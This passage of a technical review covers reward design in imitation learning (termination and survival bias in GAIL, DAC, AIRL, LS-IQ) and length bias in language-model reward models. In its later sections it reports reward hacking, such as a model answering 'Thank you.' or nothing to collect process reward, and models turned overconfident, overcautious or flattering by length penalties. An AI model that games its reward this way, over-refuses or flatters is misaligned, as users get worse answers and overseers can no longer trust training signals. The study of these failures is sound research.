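More varied recordings make the reward matter more, which helps only if the reward is good. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 on Hopper's medium-replay data, which is more varied, and 84.8 on its medium data. With the negated reward, it scored 48.1 on medium-replay and 91.5 on medium. A designer who trusts the reward should therefore prefer varied data, but one who doubts it may do better with a narrow set of good examples.

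Narrow data are risky if they favour behaviour the designer does not want. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may then fail, because pessimism keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. Their example is social bias in past decisions, such as racial or gender bias. If the recordings contain few examples of fair treatment, relabelling them with a fairer reward may not correct the policy, and the designer may have to collect different data.

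## Correcting the reward in imitation learning

An offline agent that survives for the wrong reasons may need different data. For an agent that interacts with its environment, the problem usually comes from the reward's sign or from the zero reward after an episode ends, and a designer can change both in code. The corrections require different information about the environment and fail on different tasks.

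### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), in which the discriminator scores the absorbing state as it scores any other state. A short piece of code, the wrapper, edits every stored episode, both the expert's and the learner's:

1. Add an indicator to each state, with the value 0 while the episode is running.
2. If the episode terminated, make the absorbing state the successor of the last real state. In the absorbing state the indicator is 1 and every other input is 0.
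3. Append one step that leads from the absorbing state back to itself.
4. If a time limit cut the episode off, add no absorbing state.

The return from the last real step T then includes the learned absorbing reward r_A for ever after:

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr_A + γ²r_A + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γr_A/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the last term is 99 times r_A. An implementation could insert that value directly, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than learning it by bootstrapping through the appended step. This is probably because any small change in r_A would immediately change the training target by 99 times as much.

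The wrapper makes a constant reward's contribution to the return independent of episode length. A constant c adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return over an episode of T steps, and if the absorbing state receives it too, it adds another cγᵀ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The sum is c/(1 − γ) for any T, so GAIL's reward of 0.693 at D = ½ no longer favours long episodes.

In the three-state example without the wrapper, going back once returned 2.44 and the expert's path returned 1.78. With the wrapper, the expert's episode has three steps and the looping learner's has five. The best discriminator then gives GAIL rewards of 0.606 for the move from s₁ to s₂, zero for the move back, and 0.981 both for reaching the goal and for each step in the absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns 97.7, going back once returns 96.4, and going back and forth forever returns 30.5. The reward is still never negative,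 but looping now delays the higher rewards that start when the learner reaches the goal.

DAC needs a signal that distinguishes termination from truncation. It also needs demonstrations that include their endings, so code that subsamples the demonstrations has to keep the last step. Jena and colleagues object that some environments do not allow DAC's modification. This matters less than it seems, because the wrapper edits stored episodes and need not change the simulator. An environment that reports only "done" is a bigger obstacle, because that signal doesn't show whether the episode terminated or was truncated.

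### Robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on two tasks in which the agent should finish quickly. Both use a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks on a table. In Kuka-Reach, the arm must move its gripper to a specified block in as few steps as possible. In Kuka-PushNext, it must push one block until it is next to another. A person in a virtual-reality headset steered the gripper to record the demonstrations.

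With 600 complete demonstrations, an agent that used −log(1 − D) and a zero absorbing reward failed completely. DAC learned quickly, although the human demonstrations were noisy and possibly suboptimal. Survival bias predicts this contrast, and a lack of data is unlikely to explain the failure.

The wrapper may not be the only reason the agent succeeded, however. DAC's pseudocode computes the reward as log D − log(1 − D), so the successful agent may have used a different reward formula as well as a different treatment of endings. Four runs, one for each combination of formula and treatment, would separate the two effects.

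For AIRL's reward, Kostrikov and colleagues compared training with and without a learned absorbing reward, using the same learning algorithm. They conclude that AIRL needs the correction too, which agrees with the large comparison by Orsini and colleagues.

DAC also needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL. That gain comes mainly from reusing old experience, so it is not evidence about the correction.

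### Rewards that can be positive or negative

Jena and colleagues recommend leaving the absorbing-state reward at zero and using a "neutral" reward, which can be positive or negative. They choose AIRL's log D − log(1 − D), which needs no wrapper and no information about time limits.

Their argument again uses an oracle discriminator, which now pays R for the expert's action and −R for any other. On a path of p steps, the expert's return is unchanged, while an agent that copies the expert for p − 1 steps and then alternates between a wrong action and a right one forever gets

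R(1 − γᵖ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) − Rγᵖ⁻¹/(1 + γ)

The expert and the looping agent receive the same first p − 1 rewards. After that, the expert gains Rγᵖ⁻¹ and the looping agent loses reward, so looping is worse at every discount factor. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse, since the agent collects at most p − 1 positive rewards and then a negative one.

Jena and colleagues compared this reward with log D and with their own version of DAC on the five gridworlds. The success rates were:

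| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Their version of DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The neutral reward did best on the three tasks with several endings, but its lead over log D is small. On GoToDoor, the gap is two or three trials out of 60. A different set of three seeds could reverse that gap, though probably not the much larger one between the neutral reward and DAC on the same task.

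### One absorbing state for several endings

Jena and colleagues attribute DAC's low scores to its single absorbing state. In GoToDoor, opening the blue door leads to the same state and the same stream of rewards as opening the red one. DAC scores 0.26 on that task, close to the one in four expected from always opening the nearest door.

But the discriminator also scores the last real step, and the expert never opens the blue door. Suppose each expert-like step earns r_E and opening the blue door earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, an agent that opens the blue door on its first step now gets 99r_A. An agent that takes ten expert-like steps, opening the red door on the last, gets 9.56r_E + 90.44r_A.

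If r_A equals r_E, the red door is better by only about 1% of the return. If r_A is more than about 12% higher than r_E, the wrong door is better. A weaker form of the objection therefore holds. DAC can give success a higher return than failure, but the difference is small enough for modest errors in the learned rewards to hide it.

Several details suggest that something else also limited DAC's performance. It reached only 0.83 on DoorKey, where the goal is the only ending, so DAC could not have confused it with another. It also did worse than log D on all three tasks with several endings, even though log D has a termination bias too. Jena and colleagues had changed DAC to learn only from the current policy's experience, whereas the original also reuses old experience. They report that their version learned slowly, and suspect that the absorbing reward was unstable. The original DAC might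 have done better on these tasks.

A simple remedy, which neither paper tests, would be to copy the final observation into the absorbing state instead of filling it with zeros. The discriminator could then give a different absorbing reward after each kind of ending.

### A loop that a neutral reward still pays for

The argument for neutral rewards assumes that every second step of a loop is a mistake. Some loops contain far fewer mistakes.

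On a ring of ten squares with an exit at one of them, the expert starts on a random square, walks clockwise and leaves at the exit. Every clockwise move is therefore an expert action, except walking past the exit. With an oracle discriminator, an agent standing at the exit gets R for leaving. If it keeps circling instead, each lap gives it −R once, for walking past the exit, and R nine times, so circling forever is worth about 79R at γ = 0.99. Even on a ring of three squares, it would be worth about 33R.

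A discriminator that keeps up with the learner would break this loop. Once the learner only circles, it visits all ten squares equally often, while the expert is more often on the squares just before the exit. With the best discriminator, the rewards for the nine ordinary moves then add up to about −2.5 per lap, and walking past the exit brings a large penalty. The move through the exit, which the learner never makes, gets the highest reward.

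The danger is greatest when the discriminator adapts slowly, for example because of strong regularisation. DAC's discriminator compares the expert's behaviour with a store of the learner's past behaviour, and a new loop makes up only a small part of that store at first.

On robot tasks, neutral rewards more often fail in the opposite direction. Wang trained GAIL agents with eight reward formulas, five demonstrations and PPO, a common on-policy algorithm. Three of the formulas gave these scores, on a scale where the expert scores about 1:

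| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

In the first four tasks, a fall or similar failure ends the episode, while HalfCheetah and Reacher have fixed-length episodes. The neutral reward performs as well as the positive one in the fixed-length tasks and badly in the others, as expected from termination bias. Jena and colleagues' oracle hides this problem because it rewards a policy early in training for every expert action it takes, whereas a real discriminator penalises nearly everything such a policy does.

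The learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward worked very well with TD3, an off-policy algorithm that reuses old experience. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers thought, but the bias would be hard to detect in these six tasks because none of them mainly requires the agent to finish quickly.

### Methods that learn values directly

Some newer methods have no separate reward to correct. IQ-Learn, published in 2021, learns a function Q(s,a), the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The reward is implicit in it:

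r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. When an episode ends, IQ-Learn sets V(s′) to zero. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, point out that this brings back the familiar bias, now inside the value function.

The LS-IQ method penalises large implicit rewards on both expert and learner data. When the two kinds of data have equal weight, this provably amounts to fitting the reward to fixed targets of 1/c on the expert's steps and −1/c on the learner's, where c is the strength of the penalty. In the notation used here, the best reward is (2D − 1)/c, which is bounded and equals zero at D = ½. As with AIRL's reward, its average over the learner's steps cannot be above zero, so it favours ending early when the absorbing value is zero.

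LS-IQ replaces the zero with the value of receiving the target forever:

V(s_A) = r_A/(1 − γ)

Here r_A is the expert's target in expert data and the learner's target in learner data. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the targets are 2 and −2, and the absorbing values are 200 and −200. IQ-Learn's rule counts a learner's fall as one bad step worth −2, while LS-IQ counts it as an endless series of such steps.

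Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated humanoid. With it, the value of a step that led to a fall settled near −200, and the agent learned to move. Without it, that value stayed between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, ordinary steps had an average value close to or below that of steps leading to a fall, so the agent had little incentive to stay up.

Both versions limited the values to the possible range. When the researchers also removed that limit, the values exploded in some runs. The experiment therefore supports the correction combined with the limit, but does not test the correction alone.

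The result was similar on a small task in which a point must reach the middle of an area and entering a forbidden zone ends the episode. IQ-Learn did not reach the target consistently, but the corrected version did. In both experiments, the important episode endings were failures.

LS-IQ should also work better than DAC when episodes can end in several ways, because it attaches the absorbing value to the last real step rather than to a state that all endings share. Minimising its training error gives that step a value of 200(2D − 1). Opening a door that the expert never opens then has a value of −200. Opening the red door has a positive value while the learner opens it less often than the expert does, and a value of zero once they open it equally often. These values assume a perfect fit, but a neural network may assign similar values to endings that look alike.

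### LS-IQ in drone navigation

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, found this kind of problem when they used LS-IQ to train a drone to fly fast among obstacles. An episode ended when the drone reached its goal or crashed. With targets of 2 and −2, the agent received high rewards at the end of an episode even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, and training was unstable. They changed the targets to 0 and −2, which removes the bonus for ending an episode but keeps the penalty for a bad ending. They also calculated the value of the absorbing state directly instead of bootstrapping it.

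In simulation, with 30 flights per setting, mission progress rose from 58 to 91 among sparse trees and from 32 to 58 in the densest forest. The paper labels these figures as metres, but they are presumably percentages, since the goal was only 60 metres away. Both changes were tested together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The baseline is also weaker than published LS-IQ in one respect, because it bootstraps the absorbing value, which Al-Hafez and colleagues calculate directly.

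The trained drone flew through real forests at up to 8.8 metres per second without further training. Kim and colleagues report no real flights with the original targets, so this is evidence for the whole system more than for the correction. The new targets also penalise a crash much more than they reward a successful finish. That weighting is reasonable for a drone, but it came from the designers, not from the demonstrations.

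They assembled about 100,000 short flight segments, many of which were not parts of complete episodes, and they list this as a limitation. A correction that relies on how the expert's episodes end has less information to use when the recordings stop in the middle.

### Moving targets and tighter theory

In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) replace LS-IQ's fixed targets with two that change during training. One follows the average implicit reward on expert data, and the other follows the average on learner data. They report expert-level performance on the humanoid from three demonstrations, where LS-IQ and IQ-Learn failed, but the plot for this result shows only the best quarter of episode returns from five seeds.

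Moving targets could reintroduce survival bias. Fixed targets of 1 and −1 keep the reward centred on zero, but the new objective allows both targets to become positive, and the learned reward would then be positive too because it settles between them. In all four test tasks, either a fall ends the episode or the episode length is fixed, so a positive reward would not visibly hurt performance. A run with a constant reward equal to the final learner target would show how much of the humanoid's score comes from staying upright.

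Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide newer theory for penalties like the one in LS-IQ. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, they combine a squared penalty on expert and learner rewards with a limit on how far the policy can move. They prove that the gap between learner and expert, measured with these penalties included, shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, for K training episodes and N demonstrations. This supports using the penalty when data are scarce, but it does not determine what value an implementation should give to the absorbing state.

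### Changing the size or shape of the reward

A designer can also keep a positive reward and reduce it wherever the agent strays from the expert. Wang and colleagues do this in SAIL, which multiplies the discriminator's output by a support score, an estimate of whether the expert would ever take a given action in a given state. To compute the score, they train one network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on the expert's data. The score is close to 1 where the two networks agree and falls towards 0 where they disagree.

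In Lunar Lander with early termination switched off, SAIL scored 257, GAIL 170 and the human expert 254. SAIL gave a clearly higher reward for switching the engines off after landing, which made hovering less attractive. Because the episodes had a fixed length, this is evidence that SAIL's reward is more accurate, but not that it cures survival bias. Wang and colleagues say that SAIL solves the problem only partly, probably because its reward is never negative. During training, their agents still alternated between landing and partly hovering.

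The three-state example shows this limit. A perfect support score is 1 for both of the expert's moves and 0 for the move back, whose reward was already 0. With D as the reward and γ = 0.99, going back once still returns 1.64, compared with 1.16 for the expert's path.

DAIL, the formula that Chirra and colleagues found by automated search, also gives little reward for poor imitation, but its advantage over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularised. Averaged over three games, DAIL did better than GAIL with three of the five regularisation settings and worse with the other two, including no regularisation. Because the benefit of changing the reward's shape depends this much on the discriminator, the change is a tuning choice, and the designer still has to deal with the end of the episode.

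### Choosing a correction

Code written from a textbook description will often have survival bias from the start. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, still presents −log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward. If the environment reports terminations and time limits separately, AIRL's reward with a learned reward for absorbing states is a sensible default. Otherwise, converting the task to a fixed length is safer than guessing whether it needs positive or negative rewards.

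| Task | First choice | What to avoid | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: only failure ends the episode | AIRL's reward with a learned absorbing reward, or LS-IQ | AIRL's reward or log D with a zero absorbing reward, which can teach the agent to fail early | Whether the score beats that of a constant positive reward, with survival points removed |
| Single goal: only success ends the episode | A learned absorbing reward; without a termination signal, AIRL's reward or log D | −log(1 − D) with a zero absorbing reward, which can teach the agent to loop | Episode length against the expert's, and a run with a constant negative reward |
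| Several endings, good and bad | AIRL's reward; if adding an absorbing reward, let it depend on how the episode ended | A single absorbing state for all endings, or any reward with a fixed sign | Success rate and the share of each kind of ending, over more than three seeds |
| Fixed horizon | Any of the formulas, chosen by how well the agent imitates | Demonstrations that stop at the goal while the agent's episode continues | Whether the agent behaves like the expert after reaching the goal |

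## Rewards that favour longer answers and reasoning in language models

Language models trained on human judgements tend to write longer answers, and the reward can cause this in two ways. A reward model that gives one score to a whole answer may favour length because the judgements it learned from did. If the reward is instead the sum of scores for each step, it may favour length even when every score is accurate, because each extra step with a positive score raises the total. A positive reward per step favours survival for the same reason.

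In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt x. A reward model R then learns to predict their choices, usually from the formula

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)))

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient β.

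Each answer receives one score regardless of its length, like a robot episode that lasts a single step, so the sign of the reward has no effect. Any preference for length must come from differences between scores, which the reward model learns from its data.

### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually for correctness, so that training can single out the steps that went wrong. Standard reinforcement learning adds these scores up. Suppose each score is the step's probability of being correct, and compare four answers to a maths problem:

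| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Sum of logarithms | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in four steps | 0.9 four times | 3.6 | −0.42 | 0.9 |
| Four restatements of the problem, then the same solution | 0.95 four times, 0.9 four times | 7.4 | −0.63 | 0.9 |
| Ten restatements, then a wrong answer | 0.95 ten times, 0.1 once | 9.6 | −2.82 | 0.1 |
| One-step guess | 0.7 once | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.7 |

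Summing the step scores ranks the wrong answer first, even though the process reward model gave the bad step a low score. A step that restates the problem is almost certainly correct, so it earns 0.95, and ten such steps outweigh the bad one. Like GAIL's reward, these scores are never negative, so an extra step never lowers the total.

Taking logarithms reverses the bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct, which is never positive. Each extra step therefore lowers the total unless it is certain to be correct, and the guess scores higher than the careful solution. This ranking is defensible if the scores are accurate, because the guess has a 70% chance of containing no error and the four-step solution only 66%, but it still discourages a model from showing its work.

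The minimum avoids both problems in this example, because an extra step cannot raise it and a good extra step does not lower it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the sum and the minimum in training, using a process reward model that gives wrong steps negative scores. The paper includes a training example with nine steps and a wrong result, in which the first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The scores for all nine steps add up to 2.54, and the scores for the last six add up to −0.17. The three planning steps therefore contribute 2.71, and the model would get a higher total by stopping after them. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "only thinking, not solving".

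In their alternative, a step's return is the lowest score from that step onwards, and steps after the worst one get zero. They implement it by reweighting each score rᵢ:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. In the nine-step example, where T is 1, all the steps become less likely, with the largest drop for the first wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. Training with sums collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best model scored 48.3, the same as one rewarded only for correct final answers. (The paper gives 49.3, but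 its five scores average 48.3.) Combining the minimum with known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3, though nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of summation, because the reweighting also shrinks the rewards. In the nine-step example, the largest return falls in magnitude from 2.54 to 0.32. A run with sums scaled down to match would show how much of the collapse came from large rewards.

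Using the minimum also gave the model a new way to earn reward without solving the problem. After about 270 training steps with process rewards alone, the reward kept rising while correctness fell sharply, and the model wrote answers such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that no solution would follow.

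In another version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other answers' average score from every step. Answers with more steps then lost more in total, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

Another remedy is to reward only progress. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the model's confidence in the correct answer after each step, and gives a positive reward only when confidence exceeds its previous high. If the reward equals the increase, the total reward depends on the highest confidence reached, not on the number of steps. The correct answer must be known in advance.

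Penalising the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, can lead a model to abandon its reasoning late in training, according to *Beyond Token Length* (2025). The paper penalises the number of paragraphs instead. A model could evade that penalty by writing fewer, longer paragraphs, much as Cheng and colleagues' model wrote fewer, longer steps.

Rewarding a model for writing more steps does not always produce padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an audit of a model that received three points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school maths problems, the model averaged 6.5 lines when it was right and 5.5 when it was wrong, and the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic more often. This pattern does not look like simple padding. However, the bonus stops growing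 at the third line, so the model had no incentive to write a fourth, and a reward for every line would be a harder test of whether rewarding length leads to padding.

### The length-only reward of 2023

The best-known test of length bias in rewards that score whole answers is *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-7B models in three settings. WebGPT contains general questions with human preferences between long answers. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both a better and a worse reply.

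The researchers trained one set of models with learned rewards. For another set, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

R* = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training on this formula corresponds to training a robot on a constant reward, because the formula contains no information about answer quality.

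The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with its average response length in tokens shown in brackets. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged responses to 500 prompts per setting.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
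| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward came within two percentage points of the learned reward on every dataset. The last row shows the results of picking the longest of eight answers, as a test of whether the annotators just favoured length. This gained little or nothing on WebGPT and RLCD, so length alone does not explain the wins there. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. On Stack, every method did about equally well, and the annotators' preference for longer answers could explain all the wins.

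These results show that a higher win rate is weak evidence that a reward model taught anything about quality, but they do not establish that the learned rewards taught only length. On WebGPT, the two trained models won about equally often, even though one wrote answers twice as long as the other's.

Singhal and colleagues also grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards within each bin. This left 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so those figures are uncertain. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 19% and 57%.

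The longer answer won only slightly more often in the preference data, in 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. During training, the reward models made low-confidence predictions on most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. A small imbalance in the data can apparently have a large effect on the reward because length is much easier to learn than quality.

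The researchers removed the imbalance by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, with mixed results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward's correlation with length fell only to 0.62. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the language model trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard RLHF model 57% of the time.

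A length penalty worked less well. With the penalty, training did not raise the reward on WebGPT or Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, and the model won only 44% of comparisons with standard RLHF.

### Newer reward models that penalise length

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steadily for short answers, then levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly. Because this relation is not linear, a fixed penalty per token can be too small for short answers and too large for long ones.

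In their test data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. A reward model that scored answers only by length, with longer answers scoring higher, would reach 58% accuracy overall, with 100% on those pairs and 0% on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups reveals this reliance on length.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how five reward models weigh length against correctness. For school maths problems, the researchers collected correct answers averaging 171 words and wrong answers averaging 184. They then had a language model rewrite the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. For the last column, the researchers found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates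 long answers from short ones, and subtracted it before computing the score.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

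DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, and it scored the correct answer higher mostly when it was much longer. The developers of the four newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. These models have the opposite bias and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The rewriting could have introduced mistakes into the long answers, but removing the length direction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four models, which suggests that length was the main cause.

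The newer models penalise length on some tasks but tend to score longer answers higher on others. On RewardBench2, a collection of varied prompts for testing reward models, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Longer answers may deserve higher scores on some of those prompts. Either way, a single number for "length bias" can hide opposite effects on different tasks.

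Rewards also differ in how they change output length during training. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat, using several rewards. Skywork-Llama-8B's reward shortened the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B by 4% and those of Qwen3-8B by 21%. With GPT-5 as the judge, their outputs grew by 33% and 37%. The models that wrote more also had higher average scores across the tasks, so longer output alone does not show that a reward is bad.

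Fein and colleagues also found a bias against hedging. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Hedged answers score lower and are also longer, so a length penalty adds to the incentive not to hedge.

### A length penalty that left answers less accurate

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when a developer penalises length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for the number of tokens n:

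R̃ = R − λn/100

The researchers used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. At λ = 8, an answer lost four points for an extra 50 tokens. All twelve runs lasted 600 steps, with β = 0.02 and answers limited to 256 tokens. The runs trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

They then tested the models on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For TriviaQA, a model writes its own answer and states how likely it is to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They also measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user challenged it. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

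| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
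| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens compared with no penalty, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the drop. MMLU scores stayed steady, which rules out a general loss of ability. At λ = 4, confidence and accuracy changed in the same directions as under the stronger penalty, but four seeds are too few to separate those changes from noise.

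Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases like this, where correcting one bias leads training to exploit another. In their explanation, the penalty removes hedges and the reward model already scores confident answers higher, so the language model learns to sound confident.

The fall in accuracy is better supported than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only four points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers among the trained models' outputs, and they did not count refusals. They also used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single AI judge graded the TriviaQA answers.

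The size of the penalty also matters. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token limit. The λ = 4 penalty roughly cancelled that growth. The clear harm came from the λ = 8 penalty, which pushed answers well below their original length.

The pressure can affect more than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of the same reward model, in which the features that raised its score included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. An AI judge marked both down. In earlier work with a length penalty of the same form, other language models became overcautious and refused too often.

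A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. This is only a correlation, and the models' separate one-word verdicts were not reliably linked to length. Sycophancy also did not change significantly in the training experiment's challenge test.

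### Why a fixed test set cannot show where a bias went

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They consider the change in true reward, and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one has changed:

| Change in true reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
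|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it picks the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can, in general, distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every answer in the set.

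The reason is that the outcome also depends on the starting model. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. The proof constructs four starting models that lead to four different outcomes, while the test set, the true reward and the learned reward before and after correction stay the same.

A simplified version with three numbers per answer shows how this works. Let length, confidence and quality each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 among the starting model's answers. The learned reward is the sum of all three, the true reward is quality alone, and β = 1. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated. The correction deletes length from the reward, and the formula above then gives

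change in a feature's average = −(its covariance with length under π₀)

Average length falls by 1 in every case, but the side effects differ:

| Covariance of length and quality | Covariance of length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
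| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Harmful substitution occurs when the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident and worse. Training the model to write less then also makes its answers more confident and worse. The test set does not capture these correlations, because its answers do not come from the starting model. Adding more test answers, or labels for confidence, would not help unless they reflected how this model writes.

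Scores based on rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged but affects the trained policy as much as doubling β would. A correction that also shrinks the rewards can therefore change behaviour without changing ranking accuracy.

Test scores can still be informative, even though the theorem shows that they cannot settle the question. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on a standard test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the answers each model selected, and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained with that model.

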